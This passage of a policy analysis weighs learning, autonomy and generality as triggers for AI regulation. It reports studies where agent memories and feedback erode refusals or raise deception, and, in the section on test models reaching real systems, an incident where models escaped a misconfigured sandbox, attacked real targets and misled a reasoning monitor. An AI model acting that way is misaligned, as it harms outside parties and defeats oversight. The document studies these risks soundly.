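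The post applies this argument only to changes in the weights. But if an agent's saved notes change which requests it refuses, an old test of its refusals is just as out of date as it would be after a change in the weights. Where the change is stored does matter for repairing the agent, since someone can delete a note.

### When users change the model

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers how such learning would affect the law. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 single out models by the computation used to train them, which developers can count before release. If each user's copy then learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, and the original count would be a poorer guide to what any of them could do. This is still mostly hypothetical, although Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor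 its Composer model to particular organisations. Scaffolds and tools already make training computation a less reliable measure of capability, without any change to the weights.

The other difficulty is assigning liability. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race, and a software company then adapts the model for insurers. Over months, an insurance agent's use gradually changes the adapted model until it discriminates against clients, which nobody intended. The agent probably couldn't have detected the change, and the developer, which has the expertise to detect it, no longer controls the model.

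Today the companies that understand leading models best also shape them, which makes those companies natural targets for regulation. If each user's copy of a model learned from that user, the people shaping the model would no longer be the ones who understand it best. Wilf-Townsend thinks this would also weaken laws aimed at AI companies rather than their models, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work. Regulators could monitor each user's copy, but that would mean inspecting what people do with their assistants.

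The liability argument is persuasive, but it mainly concerns how to divide duties among the developer, the software company and the insurance agent. It doesn't settle whether the insurance tool needed oversight. A tool that discriminated from its first day would need oversight at least as much as one that learned to discriminate later.

### What happens to safety as agents learn

Experiments support the claim that learning can weaken safe behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding tasks. All became less safe on standard tests, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual over a run of 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

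The same team found a larger effect when the model's weights were frozen. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through the software problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. In a separate test, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these strategies and 54.4% with them in its input. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

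A longer input can change a model's behaviour whatever the added text contains, so the strategies themselves might not be the cause. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents built up memories only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites, and then received harmful requests. In a comparison run, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out.

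| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories explains most of the rise. A five-point change for one model could be chance. But in a related experiment using memories collected in advance, all seven models tested became less safe on all three benchmarks.

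The likely reason is that a memory of a completed task describes how to do something but not when to stop. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the agent had followed a stored procedure in a setting where it was dangerous. In the tests of household tasks, though, between 18% and 39% of these cases arose because the agent had learned from its memories to format its output correctly, so it could now complete a harmful task that it had previously failed. Some of the apparent loss of caution is therefore an increase in competence. Storing examples of refusals kept unsafe behaviour down, but the agent then refused more harmless tasks as well.

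Memory can also cause harm when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient and later copies them into a reply to another. To measure such failures, they asked office assistants the same 40 questions after every 200 interactions, without letting them save the questions. They counted a failure only if an assistant without memory answered the same question safely.

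Assistants that searched their whole history eventually failed on 30% to 50% of the questions in two invented offices, while an assistant that used only recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the researchers chose questions likely to cause failures. Failure rates on a random sample of questions were lower but also rose.

They also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, which run on a user's own computer and can read its files and passwords. With all four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes made the agents more likely to expose passwords. No agent flagged the problem. The test had only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's 10% failure rate on OpenClaw is two tasks.

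The evidence on honesty is more mixed. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios and then revise their own written strategies. With no instruction about whether it could deceive, GPT-5 won 6% of its bids before the revision and 48% after it, while the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. But GPT-5 had made at least one false claim in 94% of sessions before the revision, so an evaluator would have had ample reason for concern before it learned anything.

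Feedback can matter more than how much an agent remembers. For *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading entries in agents' memories, so failure rates were high from the start. On tasks with tools, Qwen3-235B's failure rate rose from 77.1% to 83.1% over three rounds. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, it rose from 74.7% to 90.4%. On plain questions without such feedback, it was 76.9% in both the first and last rounds.

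The results of competence tests can also go out of date. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) finds that agents lose skills they had mastered as they adapt to new tasks, whether they adapt through changes to their weights, memory, skills or workflows.

### Frozen systems that do harm

A frozen system can have an up-to-date evaluation and still be dangerous. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in 371 software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools for an agent. The most cautious model refused 27 of them (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused one. The models didn't have to learn anything first to fail this test. Real accidents needn't involve learning either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that self-evolution did not itself cause.

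Frozen systems can also become less safe when their surroundings change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 real messages from one mailbox at Enron, written as the American energy company approached collapse. Violations increased even for a version with no memory. The researchers attribute this to the emails becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

Medicine has the same problem. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* argues that a locked algorithm can do more harm than an adaptive one if its training data are out of date. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence* recommends that regulators prioritize monitoring risks, including changes in the patients a device is used on and in how their measurements relate to disease. The evaluation of a frozen model can therefore stop being valid before the next update,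 contrary to the Oxford post.

A defender of the learning trigger could reply that a broad rule would cover most of the dangerous agents anyway, because many capable agents now have memory. The rule would cover the software firm's coding agent, but memory has little to do with why that agent is dangerous. The firm could escape the rule by switching off the memory while leaving the agent with full access to the customer database. A better reply is that learning was never meant to be the only trigger, but then some other property must decide which frozen systems the law covers.

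### Learning systems that hardly matter

Spam filters learn but need little oversight. The same is true of Cursor's Tab model, since a programmer can usually ignore a bad suggestion. A law that applied to every system that learns would cover both from the day they launched.

A legislature could exempt learning systems unless people use them for something important, such as hiring or medical care. That would work, but the list of important uses, more than learning ability, would then determine which systems get oversight, and the legislature would have to keep the list current.

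Covering too many systems can also make some of them less safe. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that manufacturers may freeze their models because European device law doesn't explicitly provide for the approval of self-learning ones. If learning alone triggered heavy duties, other companies would have the same incentive, and freezing a model could leave a known fault uncorrected.

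### How a provider could avoid a narrow rule

A rule limited to models that learn while people use them is easy to avoid. A provider can collect feedback during the day, retrain overnight and release a new frozen version each morning. Cursor already updates Composer in roughly this way.

Retraining in batches can erode safe behaviour too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that trained GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept the model from flattering people. The new version validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

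One way to close this gap is to count scheduled retraining as learning. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* defines adaptive systems to include both those that update almost continuously and those that manufacturers retrain periodically. This definition covers nearly every model that a company maintains. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but few people would say a product learns because its maker updates it that often. A rule using this definition would regulate change, which is reasonable, but it wouldn't need to mention learning.

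The other way to avoid a narrow rule is to store lessons outside the weights. Under a rule limited to weight changes, the coding agent whose refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% would count as a system that doesn't learn. Extending the rule to memory, instructions, tools and scaffolds would close this gap, but it would also cover every assistant that remembers its user's name.

### The assistant that remembers a name

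The best reply is to count only lasting changes that affect the behaviour the evaluation tested. Suppose an assistant stores the name Maria and greets her with it every morning. If it still refuses the same requests and makes the same mistakes, its evaluation holds. More precisely, let rᵢ(S₀) be the tested version's result on test i, and rᵢ(Sₜ) the current version's result. The evaluation has expired if, for at least one test,

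|rᵢ(Sₜ) − rᵢ(S₀)| > dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the largest change that the regulator will accept on that test. Nannini and colleagues call for research on a threshold of this general kind. They would start from a rule the EU already uses for general-purpose models, which measures a modification by the computation it takes, and extend it to changes in the behaviour of whole systems. The extension is necessary because saving a note takes no training computation at all.

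This definition is accurate but hard to apply. Anyone can check whether an assistant has a memory, but finding out whether the memory has changed its refusals requires running the tests again. If a million people use the assistant, there are a million different memories to test. A provider could instead test each memory design on invented histories of different lengths, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. That would be affordable and would show that some designs are riskier than others, but it wouldn't show what had happened to Maria's assistant.

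Safety tests of a learning system can also go out of date quickly. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have been out of date within ten rounds. A few rounds before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

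The definition also depends on testers choosing the right tests. OpenAI's flattering update did well in the company's usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, so there was no earlier result to compare with.

A regulator also cannot safely exempt memories of users as a class. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied how two weeks of conversations from 38 people changed models' answers. User profiles, which resemble the memory in commercial assistants, increased excessive agreement the most, for example by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A profile contains much more than a name, but the provider may not know which details affect the model's answers until it tests them.

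### Entry, tier or re-assessment

The argument that evaluations expire as a system learns gives little support for using learning to decide which systems need oversight in the first place. It applies only to systems that have already been evaluated, so it can't identify which systems needed an evaluation. That rule would cover a spam filter that keeps learning but leave out a non-learning agent with access to a power grid.

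The case for a tier trigger is a little stronger, since learning adds risk. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it adds less than the choice of model. In the browser tests, memories raised the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out by 5 to 16 percentage points, while the safest and least safe models were 48 points apart before they had memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer after learning than Qwen3-8B was before it. The order of those two models reversed in the household tests, so these figures don't rank models in general. But there too, the models differed more before learning than any of them changed after it.

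Learning could still justify particular duties within a tier, such as keeping a record of what a system learned and from whom. This record would help settle cases like the insurance agent's. It would be unnecessary for an assistant that never changes, however dangerous that assistant is.

The argument fits a re-assessment trigger best, because that trigger has to detect when old evidence no longer describes the current system. But learning is only one of several possible causes. A new tool can quickly make an evaluation out of date, and so can a change in the people or data the system deals with, even if the system itself stays the same.

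*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, deals with these causes together. It gives each piece of test evidence an expiry date and a list of things the evidence depends on, such as a particular model version. Someone reviews the evidence as soon as the date arrives or anything on the list changes. This applies to frozen systems as well as learning ones. Memory is hard to include in such a list because it may change every hour, and a review after every saved note would be pointless.

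Learning could instead help to set the expiry date. *R-BED* leaves the length of these periods to the adopting organisation, which could set a shorter period for an agent whose memory grows quickly. The coding agent might need new tests every month while it saves notes, but only once a year with its memory switched off, unless the firm gives it a new tool or model sooner.

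## Would autonomy be a better trigger?

Autonomy is more closely related to harm than learning is, because a system that acts without approval can do damage before anyone sees what it is about to do. But as a test for whether a law applies, autonomy excludes either almost nothing or the wrong systems, depending on its definition. It is more useful for deciding how closely people must supervise a system that the law already covers.

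### Three meanings of autonomy

The European Commission applies the widest sense of autonomy to the AI Act's definition, under which a system is autonomous if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Almost any software with a model in it would qualify. The Commission also treats a system's ability to infer its outputs as the source of its autonomy, so requiring autonomy excludes few systems that the inference requirement doesn't already exclude.

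*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower meaning, reserving "full autonomy" for systems that can make decisions and carry them out without a person's approval, such as self-driving cars.

Autonomy can also mean choosing the means to a goal. Reed and colleagues call this solution autonomy and contrast it with goal autonomy, which stays with the user. When the software firm tells its coding agent to speed up the payments page, the firm sets the goal and the agent decides whether to rewrite a database query or store more results in advance.

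| System | Produces an output nobody specified | Acts without approval | Chooses the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | No |
| CV-ranking tool whose list a recruiter reviews | Yes | No | No |
| Coding agent, with an engineer approving every command | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent, with approvals switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four systems are autonomous in the widest sense, so an entry trigger based on that sense would exclude none of them. A law that applied only to systems acting without approval would cover the spam filter and leave out the CV tool, when it should do the reverse. Asking whether a system chooses the means to its goal identifies agents best, but the boundary is unclear, because a navigation app also chooses the route to a destination its user sets, and few people would want to regulate it as an agent.

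### Duties that already depend on autonomy

Two provisions of the AI Act use autonomy to help decide how strictly a system is regulated. Under Article 7(2), before the Commission adds a new use to the high-risk list, it must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a harmful decision or recommendation. It must also consider, as separate factors, the possible extent of the harm and how easily it could be reversed. Autonomy can therefore help move a whole category of use into the high-risk tier, but only together with other factors.

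Article 14(3), which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, applies to systems that are already high-risk. It requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. If the CV tool only suggests a ranking, it might be enough for a recruiter to read the rejected applications. If the tool sends the rejection emails itself, the provider might add a two-day delay so that someone can check a sample first. The coding agent isn't normally high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it however autonomous it is.

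Regulators have gone further with cars. SAE J3016, an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3, it drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over while it stays within its permitted conditions, and a level 5 car could drive anywhere. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites these levels as evidence that a scale of automation can anchor regulation where safety is critical.

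California's permits work in a similar way. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver in the car, and six have one to test without. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a carmaker must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. For heavy trucks, each stage requires 500,000 miles.

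Autonomy works well as a trigger for cars because it is easy to check whether a car has a driver, and because every car does the same job. A driverless car and a supervised one can cause the same crash, so the main difference between them is whether someone is there to prevent it. The possible harm varies much more across AI systems in general. Reed and colleagues make the related point that testing and certification rules for machines like self-driving cars are too specific to each activity to support general conclusions.

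### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars from the robotaxi company Waymo entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes a second incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways by restricting its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

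The cars had been no less autonomous in October, when they were allowed on freeways. The regulator acted on what the cars did, particularly their repeated entries into construction zones. These reports don't suggest that the cars had learned to behave this way. After earlier trouble in construction zones, Waymo had already updated their software in a six-week recall so that they would handle closures better (*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann, 2026, covers their planned return in July). Requiring new tests after every significant update might have revealed that the problem remained, but a rule based on the level of autonomy would not have triggered a review.

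Autonomy did shape the remedy. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car, so the ban depends on whether a specialist is present. The DMV's new rules let it limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations and weather conditions, so it could remove driverless cars from freeways without withdrawing the whole permit. Before the driverless cars return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

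### Five levels for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a similar scale for agents, based on the user's role. Their example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI, but the last column of the table applies the scale to the coding agent.

| Level | User's role | How work is divided | Coding agent on the slow payments page |
|---|---|---|---|
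| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | Suggests a line of code when the engineer asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | Repairs the page while the engineer repairs the database |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Asks whether speed matters more than memory use |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it can't continue or needs consent | Stops to ask for a password, or before changing the live database |
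| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has only a log and an off-switch | Repairs and releases the page by itself |

Suppose the engineer has been approving every command and now switches approvals off. The agent's model, tools and memory stay the same, but its level rises. It is hard to say from which level to which, because the scale combines who plans with who approves, and the switch changes only who approves. Before the change, the agent did its own planning, as at level 3 or 4, but needed consent for every action, as at level 1. Afterwards, it is at level 4 if it still stops to ask for missing passwords. It doesn't reach level 5 as long as the engineer can interrupt it and give new instructions.

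Feng and colleagues suggest a use for the scale that would suit a regulator, in which an independent body issues an "autonomy certificate" for an agent. The certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below that level, and the body would check this with private tests. Adding a tool that can change a database, or moving the agent to a different working environment, would invalidate the certificate. Minor updates could go through a faster renewal.

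They propose measuring the level by running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then increasing human involvement until it passes. This would identify an agent that can't proceed without approval, but the level would also depend on how capable the agent is. Of two agents that work unsupervised, one that fails its tasks would get a lower level than one that succeeds. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a method that takes less work, which is to score an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, without setting it any tasks. This method can detect whether an agent has to ask for approval, but not whether the person who approves has read the request.

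### How much autonomy people allow in practice

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have to approve each action by default, but they can let the agent approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

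Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains that people stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more correction no matter how closely users watched.

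The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown quickly. Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models are probably not the whole reason. People also came to trust the agent with longer jobs, and the product around the model improved.

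Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the model, the product's design and the user's habits, so it is not a fixed property of a model or system. The model affects autonomy when it stops to ask for clarification, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A test before release can examine the model and the product, but it can't measure how much supervision a customer will still provide after 750 sessions.

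The same study argues against laws that require a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit if no such law passed. The study's data also come from one company's products, mostly from programming, where people can test the results fairly easily. In medicine or law, a user who waits for something to look wrong may notice a mistake too late.

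### When test models reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released versions have, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

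Anthropic says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, for example by treating clear signs of the real internet as part of a simulation, and that they pursued the task recklessly. Neither problem involves learning during use. In the case of the company with the shared name, four separate runs attacked the same target, which suggests a tendency the model had from the start. Anthropic also looked for a cause in the models' training and found no single one.

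The text that built up during a run had some influence on the models. When researchers showed fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, individual results from its run without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. But this influence ended with the run, so it isn't learning in the sense of a lasting change. A rule for systems that learn would have given no reason to single out these models.

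Autonomy clearly contributed, since a person who had to approve each command might have noticed an unfamiliar outside address. But the same autonomy would have done no harm in a closed environment, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Feng and colleagues think level 5 agents may be justified in closed environments, where their actions can't affect the outside world. These tests were supposed to run in such an environment, but it wasn't actually closed.

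Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too. Autonomy therefore has to be judged together with what an agent can access and what it can do with that access. Anthropic runs evaluations like these before release, so a trigger that applied only to systems already on the market would not have covered them, whatever property it was based on.

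### Approval in name only

A rule based on acting without approval assumes that approval means something. Suppose a bank's software recommends 1,000 loan decisions a week, and 20 of them are wrong. If loan officers catch a share c of the errors, the number that reach customers is

20 × (1 − c).

Officers who catch 90% of the errors let two through. If they come to trust the software and catch only 10%, they let 18 through, almost as many as if the bank had no officers. Yet an officer signs every decision in both cases, so the rule would treat the software as equally safe.

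Reed and colleagues acknowledge the danger that people will eventually rubber-stamp a system's suggestions, and leave it to the regulated company to prevent this through training and procedures. Lassiter and Bent list over-reliance as a risk even at level 1 of the autonomy scale they discuss. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make human overseers aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness may not help someone who has to sign 200 files in a morning. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft version of the article for placing little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities.

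Agents make the problem worse, because they can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs its user to click to approve first. If the user always clicks, the two agents pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

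An attentive person can be misled as well. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor too. An engineer who relied on the same explanation when approving commands could easily have made the same mistake.

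The bank could measure whether approval works by slipping 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into the officers' files each month and counting how many they reject. If they reject only two, the bank should treat the software as if it acted alone. This takes some staff time, but a regulator would learn much more from it than from a signature.

### Harm without autonomy, and autonomy without harm

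Some systems can contribute to serious harm without taking any action. A biological design tool may only propose proteins when a scientist asks. If someone uses it to design a toxin, people still order the materials and do the laboratory work. The tool has almost no autonomy, and requiring approval for its actions would achieve nothing because it doesn't act.

Reed and colleagues argue that autonomy doesn't alter regulatory responsibility where a system only analyses and presents information, because a person makes the final decision. That is a reasonable way to assign blame afterwards, but it doesn't settle whether the provider should have tested the tool before releasing it.

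Plenty of automation is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million actions by customers' agents on two scales from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for similar tasks. The table gives some of the extremes.

| Task | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
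| Repairing live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A rule that applied above an autonomy score of 7 would cover the meeting reminders and miss the chemicals. Anthropic chose these examples because they were extreme, so they don't show how often such a rule would go wrong. The scores are also rough, and some of the actions may have been tests or simulations. Still, the examples show that autonomy and risk can differ widely in real use. Some tasks scored high on both, such as hiding code that steals access keys, though Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security evaluations.

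Part of the difference comes from what an action does and whether anyone can reverse it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person's approval doesn't change whether an action can be reversed. An old version of a file is easy to restore whether or not somebody approved the change, while an email to a customer can't be unsent. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000. A firm could let its coding agent edit a test copy freely and require approval only before it deletes live data. The agent would still be highly autonomous most of the time, but a person would supervise it where a mistake could do serious harm.

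### A property that a customer can switch on

A provider can't fully control an agent's autonomy if the deployer can change it with a setting. Suppose a law put agents that act without approval in a higher tier. If the regulator classified agents by the most autonomous setting available, nearly every coding agent would be in that tier, including those whose users read every command. If it classified them by the setting in use, the firm's coding agent could enter and leave the tier within hours.

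It would be better to divide the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider would have to test the product at its most autonomous setting, since some customers will certainly use it, and explain what supervision the product needs at that setting. The deployer would take on further duties only if it chose that setting. Article 14(3) similarly distinguishes measures that the provider builds in from those that the deployer carries out. An autonomy certificate could also set an upper limit on autonomy, so that a hospital, for example, would receive a version of the agent whose approvals can't be switched off.

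### The case for special rules for agents

The strongest argument for using autonomy as the trigger is that it undermines assumptions behind the rest of the law. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at release, that its level of risk is fairly stable, and that human users come between the system and its effects. Agents make all three assumptions doubtful. One of their examples is a Claude agent that ran an office vending machine for Anthropic. It did parts of the job well, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

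These losses came from many decisions over several weeks, and no single output explains them. The Act's accuracy requirement is hard to apply to such a system because it depends on each output having a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems that people deploy so that they don't have to supervise them. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, call this conflict the "human oversight paradox".

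Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, reach a similar conclusion by looking at the companies that use agents. Regulation normally holds a company responsible because its staff can foresee and control risks. With an agent, the developer may know the model's weaknesses and the user may know the task, but neither knows both. Treating the agent like an employee doesn't solve this, because it may take different risks than its employer would and can't reliably explain why it acted. Reviewing the agent's actions afterwards is also a weak safeguard if it has already made a payment.

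These arguments show that autonomous systems need different duties, such as limits on what an agent can access, continuous monitoring and a quick way to stop it, but not that every autonomous system needs heavy ones. The vending machine agent was about as autonomous as commercial agents get, and its losses were trivial. The same agent would need far more oversight if it managed a hospital's drug budget, even though it would be no more autonomous.

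Autonomy is therefore useful as one factor in a tier trigger, which is how Article 7(2) uses it, and as a guide to the type of supervision. For re-assessment, it is useful only when supervision itself changes, but rules triggered only by learning or new software would miss those changes. If the software firm tested its coding agent with an engineer approving every command, it should test the agent again before switching approvals off, even though the agent's weights, notes and tools haven't changed.

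## Would generality be a better trigger?

Generality matters to regulators because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general system. But generality is a much weaker guide to how much harm a system could do, since a narrow model can be more dangerous than most general ones. The AI Act uses generality mainly to decide which developers must document their models and inform the companies that build on them, and it suits that purpose fairly well.

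### Why rules based on purpose have trouble with general systems

The AI Act's high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The CV-ranking tool has one clear purpose, so its vendor knows before launch that the tool is high-risk and can test it on realistic job applications. A general assistant has no fixed purpose. One customer will use it to draft newsletters, another to check contracts, and a third to help choose which employees to dismiss.

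A product can also be more general than its stated purpose. The vendor sells the coding agent for programming, but the agent can read files and follow instructions in plain English, so an employee could give it a folder of CVs and ask for the ten best candidates. The vendor never intended this use. Even if the vendor could have foreseen it, the use would still fall outside the intended purpose, because Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" that way.

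### The legal definition and the 10²³ figure

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act applies to models, not whole systems. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products. The model's provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

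The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible and offer an indicative criterion instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can produce language, including speech and computer code, or turn text into images or video.

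The figure comes from a recital of the Act, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general enough. Parameters are mostly weights. Training computation combines a model's size with the amount of data, and a common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. With a billion parameters, a model reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. With ten billion, it needs only 1.7 trillion.

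The Commission first proposed 10²² operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its reference examples came from universities and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. Even so, by July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the higher figure and another 126 that possibly did, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

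The type of output matters because, in the Commission's view, a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other output does. But a model that meets the criterion can still fall outside the definition if it does only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it can fall inside if it is unusually general. The Commission's examples of the first exception are models that each used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

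| What the developer trained the model to do | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes, it produces text | No |
| Read text aloud | Yes, it produces speech | No |
| Sharpen images or fill in missing parts | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Generate songs from a description and lyrics | Yes, the singing counts as speech | No |
| Generate sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | Yes | No |
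| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Model the weather or physical systems | No | No |

The image examples include a sharpening model, which arguably shouldn't meet the criterion, because the criterion refers to images made from text and this model starts from another image. The result is the same either way, because the model does only one job.

These cases are easy because each model does one thing. Suppose the developer of the transcription model adds translation, then meeting summaries, then answers to questions about what people said. At some point the model becomes general-purpose, but the guidelines don't identify that point, so the developer has to decide what "significant generality" means.

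The Commission has said that it may later use benchmarks too. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidance up to July 2026 and includes no revised version of the 2025 guidelines. The classification now has practical consequences. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

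### Measuring generality directly

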